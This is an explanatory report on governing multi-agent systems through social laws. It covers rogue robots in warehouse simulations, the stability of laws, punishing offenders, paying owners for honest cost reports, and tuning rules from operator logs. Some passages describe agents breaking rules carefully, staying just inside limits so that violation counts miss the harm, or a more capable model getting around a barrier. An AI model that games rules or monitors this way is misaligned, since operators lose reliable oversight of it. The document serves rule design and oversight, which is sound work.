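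Southey's simulation let robots continue after a collision, which is why the Stalker and the Cutthroat hardly slowed the other robots down. In a warehouse, one serious collision could disable a robot.

The Gentleman is a different kind of problem because it gains a lot by breaking the law carefully. It works out which squares nearby robots might lawfully enter next and stays out of them. It reached 313,870 goals, about five times as many as a law-abiding robot, and caused no collisions even in tests of a billion steps. The Cutthroat, which breaks the law recklessly, reached only 1.4% more goals than the Gentleman, and the highest collision count in its simulation was about 16,000.

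But the Gentleman depends on the other robots obeying the law. It can predict their moves because the law allows so few, and a second rogue would make its predictions less reliable. Southey did not test a group made up only of Gentlemen, so the result doesn't show that the robots could do without the law.

Southey suggests letting a robot leave its prescribed path once it has waited longer than it would ever have to if every robot obeyed. It would go round the obstacle as carefully as a Gentleman, then return to its path. This might defeat an Anarchist but would not stop a Stalker, and two robots making detours at the same time could collide unless each allowed for any move the other might make. For moving rogues, Southey proposes a central authority that warns the other robots or tells them to block the offender, though the authority may be unable to watch every robot. These remedies are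 also untested.

### When breaking the law pays

The Gentleman's success illustrates an objection to social laws, that agents may gain by breaking them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein hold that rules of interaction should be stable, meaning that no designer can gain by building an agent that departs from the agreed behaviour. They consider stability especially important when new agents keep joining, because it gives newcomers no reason to behave differently. A useful law may not be stable, because an agent that can reach its goals by obeying it might do even better by disobeying.

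Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, treat obedience as a choice that each agent makes. In their example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. The law requires whichever agent has it to hand it over at the next step. The table shows how far each agent moves up its own list of goals compared with having no law, with agent 1's result first:

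| | Agent 2 obeys | Agent 2 disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 obeys | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 disobeys | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 obeys, agent 1 does better by disobeying, because it will always get the resource back and can also keep it. If agent 2 disobeys, agent 1 gains nothing whether or not it obeys. Agent 1 therefore never loses by disobeying, and neither does agent 2. If both disobey, the law achieves nothing. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a law that every agent would choose to obey if the others did.

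Tennenholtz looks for stable laws among agents that judge each choice by the result it guarantees them when the other agent obeys the law. A law is stable if all of an agent's lawful choices guarantee it the same result and no forbidden choice guarantees it more. If some lawful choices guaranteed less than others, the agent would have no reason to use them.

In this invented example, two agents share two machines. Agent 1 works faster on the machine that agent 2 is using, because it can reuse agent 2's files, but agent 2 works faster alone. Either agent can also seize both machines, which succeeds if the other is on machine 1 but causes a crash if it is on machine 2. Agent 1 finishes this many jobs:

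| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 on machine 1 | Agent 2 on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Machine 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Seize both | 4 | 0 |

Agent 2 finishes two jobs if the agents use different machines and one if they share. Seizing both machines gives agent 2 the same results as it gives agent 1. An agent finishes nothing if the other seizes both machines.

A convention that assigns each agent a machine is unstable here. Agent 2 gains by moving if both are assigned the same machine, and agent 1 gains by moving if they are assigned different ones. A law that only forbids seizing both machines is stable. An agent that uses either machine is guaranteed to finish one job, while an agent that seizes both might finish none, because it doesn't know where the other will be. The law is more stable than the convention because it leaves the agents more freedom. Tennenholtz shows that some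 encounters have a stable law but no stable convention, and that others have neither.

This kind of stability depends on what agents want. If the other agent is equally likely to use either machine, an agent averages 1.5 jobs by obeying and 2 by seizing both. An agent that maximises its average result would therefore break the law. Tennenholtz's assumption fits a contractor that must promise a certain number of finished jobs, but not one that can make up for a bad day later.

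### Agents that punish offenders

Brafman and Tennenholtz consider agents that do maximise their average result. They propose that the designer build some reliable agents to punish any agent that breaks the law, and make this widely known. If the threat is strong enough, no rational designer will build an agent that breaks the law, and the punishing agents will never have to act.

In their worked example, agents meet in random pairs, over and over. At each meeting both choose whether to cooperate, as the law requires, or to exploit the other. Agent 1's payoff comes first:

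| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| Agent 1 exploits | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

An offender that meets an ordinary law-abiding agent gets 10 instead of 2, a gain of 8. A punishing agent exploits a known offender, so the offender gets −5 at best, a loss of 7. The offence is unprofitable only if the ratio of punishing agents to ordinary law-abiding agents exceeds 8 to 7.

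Suppose an offender could meet any of 30 other agents. If 16 of them punish, it averages (14 × 10 − 16 × 5) / 30 = 2, the same as it would get by obeying. With 17, it averages 1.5 and has a reason to obey. More than half of the population must therefore be able to punish. This takes a lot of extra work, because punishing agents need to observe other agents' meetings, or receive reports of them, and change their behaviour when they find an offender.

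In general, the share of punishing agents must exceed

gain / (gain + loss)

where *gain* is what an offender gains from a law-abiding agent and *loss* is what it loses to a punishing one. A harsher punishment reduces the share. If punishing agents could reduce an offender's payoff to −50, the loss would be 52 and the necessary share would fall from 53% to 13%, or five of the 30 agents. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that the designer can find the harshest available punishment by solving a game in which the punishing agent's only aim is to minimise the offender's payoff.

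The designer can also choose a law that agents gain less by breaking. In a second example, two cooperating agents get 0 each rather than 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. A law that requires both to cooperate then gives the pair a total of 0, as does a law that lets one agent, chosen at random, exploit the other. Under the first law, an offender gains 10 from each law-abiding agent, and more than two thirds of the agents must punish. Under the second, only the agent in the losing role can gain by disobeying, which improves its result from −10 to −5. An offender therefore gains an average of 2.5 per meeting, so just over a third of the agents must punish. The second law works only if agents accept occasional large losses in return for equally large gains.

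The proposal assumes that offenders calculate correctly and that nothing malfunctions. If a faulty agent exploited others by accident, punishing it would lower its payoff without correcting the fault.

An agent that learns from experience may also have to be punished before it changes its behaviour. Brafman and Tennenholtz study how one agent could teach another this way, and find that the payoffs can make such teaching impossible. In one case, the learner gets at least 5 from the unwanted action and at most 3 from the desired one, whatever the teacher does. A designer would then need to change the environment or prevent the unwanted action.

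### Paying owners who may misstate their costs

A designer can also pay agents' owners to accept restrictions, but this gives owners a reason to exaggerate what the restrictions cost them. Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a mechanism under which owners do best by reporting these costs honestly.

In their example, two agents save data in their own caches and move it to shared storage when the caches fill up. Only one agent should write to the storage at a time. An agent first requests control and then writes, but without a law the other agent can write at the same moment and cause an error. Each forbidden action costs agent 1 10 units and agent 2 15. Wu and colleagues compare eight laws, including these:

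| Law | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| No agent may write while the other has control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| No agent may write while it has control itself | 62 | 25 | 37 |
| Agent 1 may not request control, or write while agent 2 has it | 86 | 30 | 56 |
| Agent 2 may not request control, or write while agent 1 has it | 86 | 45 | 41 |
| No agent may write while the other has control, and an agent with control must write | 106 | 50 | 56 |

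The best of the eight laws forbids each agent to write while the other has control. But if the designer paid owners whatever they reported, agent 1's owner could report a cost of almost 34 for a restriction that really costs 10, and this law would still rank first.

The mechanism separates the payment from the report. The designer announces the method, collects the reports and chooses a law. To limit overpayment, the designer adds a margin to each reported cost before comparing the laws. The margin depends on how likely the designer thinks different costs are. If every cost from 0 to 40 is equally likely, the margin equals the report, so the designer counts each reported cost double.

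If the designer considers only the eight laws, and the honest reports are 10 and 15, the best law still scores highest, at 90 − 20 − 30 = 40. It would remain the best choice until agent 1's reported cost rose to 14 or agent 2's rose to 19, so the designer pays their owners 14 and 19. The total of 33 leaves the designer with 57 rather than 65, so getting honest reports costs it 8.

Agent 1's owner makes a profit of 4 by reporting the true cost of 10, and cannot do better with a false report:

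| Reported cost | Result | Payment | True cost | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Three restrictions on agent 1 | 27 | 30 | −3 |
| 10 | One restriction on agent 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | One restriction on agent 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | No law | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the report is low, restricting agent 1 appears to cost little, so the designer chooses the law that shuts it out of the storage. The payment of 27 is calculated from the reports at which the number of restrictions would change. The number would fall from three to one at a report of 6.5 and from one to none at 14, so the owner gets 6.5 for each of two restrictions and 14 for the third.

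In their 2017 version, Wu and colleagues let each agent control only one possible step, so they needed just one such threshold per agent. Finding several thresholds requires repeating the integer programming that chooses a law.

The designer must also know in advance how likely each cost is. If its estimates are wrong, it may choose a less profitable law or pay more than necessary.

Wu and colleagues call the method self-enforcing because owners can expect not to lose by accepting the law. But an owner that has already received its payment of 14 could save another 10 by letting its agent break the law. The model avoids this problem by removing the forbidden actions once the designer chooses the law. An operator that cannot remove them would have to withhold payment until it had checked that the agent obeyed the law.

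## Noticing that a rule is too tight or too loose, and changing it

Before launch, a designer can only compute how a rule should work. Once agents are working under it, the operator's logs show how it does work, as long as they record more than violations. Six quantities are worth recording:

| Quantity | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per thousand actions | Whether agents still interfere with each other | It rises with the number of agents, even if the rule works as before |
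| Goals completed | Whether agents can still do their jobs | It also depends on the model and the tasks |
| Waiting time | The delay the rule causes | It leaves out detours |
| Legitimate actions blocked | Work the rule stops needlessly | It leaves out actions that agents never attempt because they know the rule |
| Exceptions requested | Where the rule does not fit the work | Some agents give up without asking, and people may approve requests without reading them |
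| Violations that did no harm | Whether the forbidden action is really dangerous | Agents may break the rule only when it is safe |

Somebody has to review a sample of the blocked actions to judge how many were legitimate. Conflict rates are comparable only between periods with similar numbers of agents.

The quantities are most useful in combination:

| Diagnosis | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Too tight | Few conflicts, but long waits, many legitimate actions blocked and mostly harmless violations |
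| Too loose | Agents obey the rule and still conflict, and the rule blocks little |
| Aimed at the wrong action | Conflicts are as common as before the rule, but it blocks many legitimate actions |
| Out of date | Figures that used to be good get worse after a change in the agents, their number or their tasks |

A low conflict rate alone is weak evidence that a rule works, because the agents might not have conflicted without it either. Tightening the rule may not help when the rate is high. Stricter locks, for example, would not stop agents from repeating each other's tasks.

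*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which strict controls reduced welfare by 40.2% but left the measure of harm at 0.300, the same as without controls. An operator who looked only at harm might have tightened the controls further, even though they weren't reducing it. In another simulation, agents deliberately operated close to the limits. Welfare was the highest of any scenario, but harm rose to 0.353. A count of violations could miss this increase, since an agent can stay just inside a limit and still do damage.

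### Deriving rules from observed conflicts

A program can do some of this monitoring and revise the rules itself. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, introduced IRON, the program that merged rules about emergency vehicles only after it had made each one separately. IRON starts with no rules and repeats five steps while the agents are working:

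1. It looks for conflicts, such as two cars colliding at a junction.
2. For each conflict, it compares the situation just before with the result, and proposes a rule that would have made one of the cars stop.
3. It scores the rules that applied in the last step.
4. It drops rules that score badly and merges groups of rules that score well into a more general one. If a general rule later does badly, it splits the rule up again.
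5. It sends the current rules to the agents.

Each rule has two scores. Effectiveness measures whether obeying the rule prevents conflict, and necessity measures whether breaking it causes conflict. With the weights that Morales and colleagues chose, the scores for one period are

effectiveness = *g* / (*g* + 5*b*)

necessity = 2*h* / (2*h* + *s*)

where *g* is the number of times agents obeyed the rule and no collision followed, *b* the number of times they obeyed and a collision did follow, *h* the number of violations that led to a collision, and *s* the number that did not. Suppose cars obey a rule 100 times, with five collisions, and break it 40 times, with ten. Its effectiveness is 95 / (95 + 25), or about 0.79, and its necessity is 20 / (20 + 30), or 0.4. IRON combines each new score with the earlier ones, so that one unlucky moment does not decide a rule's fate.

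IRON drops a rule if either score stays below 0.2, after allowing for how much the score varies. It merges rules only if both scores stay above 0.6 for every rule being merged. It leaves a rule alone between these limits, so it doesn't change the rules every time a score moves a little.

The test was a simulated junction of two roads, so crowded that cars filled more than 40% of the squares. Each car ignored the rules in 30% of its decisions. In all 100 runs, IRON found a stable set of rules under which cars that obeyed did not collide. In a typical run, it created its last new rule at step 3,215 and last merged rules at step 3,349. By then it had tried 16 rules and ended with four.

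One of the four rules, which requires a car to stop for a car coming from its left, had a necessity of 0.90. Another, which requires a car to stop if there is a car directly in front going the same way, had a necessity of only 0.33, meaning roughly one violation in five led to a collision. Most of the time the car in front moves on and stopping was unnecessary, but without the rule some cars would collide. Morales and colleagues call such rules preventive. An operator who saw that four violations in five did no harm might have dropped the rule by mistake.

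A trip across the junction takes 19 steps if nothing is in the way. It took an average of 27 under IRON's rules and 46 with traffic lights. The lights let cars in from only one of the four directions at a time, which is stricter than most real lights, so the comparison makes IRON look better than it should.

IRON found stable rules in every run even when cars broke half of the rules. When cars broke more than half, it became less reliable because it kept switching preventive rules on and off. When they broke more than 80%, it never found stable rules.

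The scores have two weaknesses that matter outside a simulation. When several rules apply in a collision, IRON attributes the collision to all of them, because it cannot identify which one was at fault. It also doesn't account for how severe a collision is. A necessity below 0.2 means that fewer than one violation in nine caused a collision, and IRON can drop such a rule even if each of those collisions wrecked a robot.

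### Later programs

According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), IRON produced more stable and more compact rule sets than its predecessor, BASE. *Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, developed the approach further, again using a central authority that watches for undesirable states and writes rules to avoid them.

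Whether a rule seems too tight or too loose depends on what the authority counts as undesirable. If it looks only for collisions, it may write one rule to stop for cars on the left and another to stop for cars on the right. Together, these rules can prevent collisions by stopping every car, and the authority would not count that as a problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a method by Riad and Golpayegani that considers several objectives, including conflicting ones.

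IRON can set rules for cars, but it does not check whether obeying them is in the cars' interest. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) make rules compete. Rules that benefit the agents who follow them spread through the population and the others die out, so a rational agent would choose to obey the rules that remain. The researchers tested this method in simulated traffic too.

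An operator may prefer to collect recordings of agents' behaviour, label them good or bad, and then look for the smallest change to the rules that separates the two. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-complete, and suggests looking for rules that correctly classify most, rather than all, of the recordings.

### Relaxing a rule on trial

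IRON can measure whether a rule is necessary only because the cars break rules at random. An operator has no violations to learn from if software makes the forbidden action impossible. Agents that can break the rule may choose the safest moments to do so, as Southey's Gentleman did. In either case, the operator can learn more by lifting the rule for a randomly chosen part of the traffic.

In this invented example, a rule blocks 500 actions a week. The operator lifts it for a tenth of the traffic for ten weeks, which lets through about 50 of these actions a week. Of the 500 actions in the trial, 480 are harmless and 20 do damage. Without the rule, the operator should therefore expect about 480 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones every week.

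A rule that is wrong 96% of the time can still be worth keeping if the harmful actions it blocks would do enough damage. Suppose a rule blocks 500 actions a week, 480 of them harmless, and each harmless action it blocks wastes 10 minutes of an agent's time. The rule then wastes 80 hours a week, and it is worth keeping if the 20 harmful actions would each waste more than 4 hours. If each would take half an hour to repair, dropping the rule would save 70 hours a week, but if each would destroy 20 hours of work, dropping it would lose 320 hours a week.

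In general, dropping the rule pays if

*q* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *B*

where *q* is the share of blocked actions that are harmful, *H* the cost of a harmful one and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. With *q* at 4%, *H* has to be less than 24 times *B*. The trial does not fix *q* exactly, and a true share between about 2.5% and 6% would fit the result. The break-even cost is then somewhere between about 2.6 and 6.5 hours. The operator needs a longer trial only if the real cost is in that range.

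The operator should also look at what the 20 harmful actions had in common. Suppose 18 of them changed a file that another agent had opened within the last hour. A narrower rule that forbids only this would block 60 actions a week, of which 42 would have been harmless. The weekly losses, in hours, would be:

| Cost of a harmful action | Keep the rule | Narrow it | Drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 80 | 8 | 10 |
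| 4 hours | 80 | 15 | 80 |
| 20 hours | 80 | 47 | 400 |

The original rule is better than the narrow one only if a harmful action does more than 36.5 hours' worth of damage. But the operator found the narrow rule by looking at these 20 cases, so it will probably do a little worse on new ones, and a second trial would show how much worse.

### What a trial can miss

Ten weeks without a disaster is very weak evidence that disasters are rare. If none of the 500 actions in the trial causes one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean three disasters a week once the rule is removed. To be reasonably sure of no more than one a year, the operator would need about 78,000 trial actions without a disaster, which would take 30 years at 50 a week. If an action could do irreversible harm, it is better to run the trial on copies of the data or leave that action out.

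A small trial can also understate conflicts. Suppose damage occurs only when two agents take the forbidden action at about the same time. If the rule is lifted for a tenth of the traffic, both actions get through in only one such encounter in a hundred. An operator who sees 2 conflicts a week and multiplies by ten will expect 20 once the rule is lifted entirely, but there will be about 200. For rules of this kind, the trial should lift the rule for everyone in one separate project or one part of the warehouse, instead of for scattered actions everywhere.

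### Learning which actions to remove

Agents that pursue their own interests can make each other worse off without any visible conflict, like the drivers on Braess's shortcut. When this happens, a designer can't tell from the logs which action to forbid.

In *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, Oesterle and Sharon (2023) search for restrictions that apply equally to all agents and improve their combined result. Their program first finds an equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent gains by changing only its own action. If there are several, it takes the one with the lowest combined result. It then tries removing a small range around each action used in that equilibrium, finds the new equilibrium, and repeats the process from each result. Finally, it keeps the restriction with the best outcome.

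The program can ignore actions that the agents don't take in the bad equilibrium, because removing them would leave that equilibrium in place. An operator whose agents have settled into a bad equilibrium can therefore check whether the rule forbids anything they do in it. If it doesn't, the rule is aimed at the wrong action and cannot get them out.

In one example, two firms each decide how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. Without a restriction, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. If neither may produce more than 27 units, each earns 1,458, or 12.5% more. Across a range of such games, the program found restrictions that removed about 25% of the possible outputs and raised total profit by about 12.5%, as the theory predicts.

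But the total includes only the firms. The restriction raises the price from 48 to 66, so customers pay more for fewer goods, and a regulator would normally forbid the firms from agreeing to it. A program that learns restrictions will likewise ignore anyone the operator leaves out of the objective.

The method requires the operator to know every agent's payoffs. In *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle (2024) studies programs that learn restrictions by observing the agents, without access to their internal workings. These restrictions improved the agents' combined results in experiments, but Oesterle expects no efficient method for the general problem, because the agents keep changing their behaviour while the program learns.

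A restriction can also do harm. *RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two agents settle on an outcome worth 4 to each. Forbidding the action they use leaves them with at most 2.

They also show how a good rule goes out of date. They join two of Braess's networks together, so that some drivers use one route and some another. The best closure depends on which group is larger. These are the travel times:

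| Where most drivers are going | All roads open | One road closed | Two roads closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first route | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Along the second route | 25 | 26 | 24 |

An authority would be right to close one road when most drivers were using the first route. If traffic later moved to the second route, the same closure would make trips slower than no closure, even though nobody had broken or changed the rule.

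On a larger random network, closing a road and charging tolls each cut travel time by about 3%. Tolls gave longer trips to drivers who cared more about money, whereas the closure affected all drivers almost equally. Oesterle and colleagues chose a network where a closure would help, so the 3% is not an estimate for typical networks.

### What it costs to change a rule

Changing a rule takes work, even if the new one is better. In the example above, with each harmful action counted as 4 hours, the narrow rule saves 65 hours a week. If reprogramming and testing the agents takes 520 hours, the change needs eight weeks to save as much time as it took. An operator who plans to replace the model in six weeks should probably wait, because the new model may need a different rule.

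Loosening a rule can also break the plans of agents that relied on it. The operator can avoid this by loosening the rule only in ways that preserve those plans, or by warning the agents' owners first. Trying the looser rule on a random sample of traffic helps to find such agents, but only those that happen to encounter the newly allowed actions.

Tightening a rule can also cause problems, because it may remove an action that an agent has learned to depend on. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this by training single agents with every action available on the best path, then taking some away. It reports finding no earlier research on restrictions of this kind that agents first meet after training, so designers have little evidence to guide them.

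Agents that join later may learn the rules by watching others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated agents that gather apples beside a river that some of them must keep clean. A newcomer starts by considering 68 possible rules and assumes that the other agents all follow the same ones. If an agent passes up an apple in another's territory, the newcomer assigns a higher probability to a rule against taking it.

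With five rules in force, the newcomer had learned 83% of them after 300 steps. But only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, so it believed in about two false rules for every real one. Some of the false rules were near copies of real ones, and others came from coincidence. Newcomers concluded, for example, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Newcomers also tended to conclude that farmers had no duty to pay the cleaners. Farmers did have this duty, but they often could not catch the cleaners to pay them.

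A repealed rule could survive in the same way. If experienced agents keep avoiding an action out of habit, newcomers may infer that it is still forbidden and avoid it too. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test a repeal, but when they replaced agents one by one, a ban on picking too many apples persisted even if each agent stayed for only 50 steps. But duties such as cleaning the river faded even when agents stayed for 600 steps. An operator should tell every agent what the current rules are rather than leave newcomers to copy the others.

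A new model can make a rule unnecessary or inadequate even if the tasks stay the same. Yadav and colleagues found that a protocol that helps one model may add little with another. A more capable model may also find a way around a barrier that stopped the old one. It is safest to run the new model under the old rule and compare the six quantities with their earlier values before trying to relax the rule.
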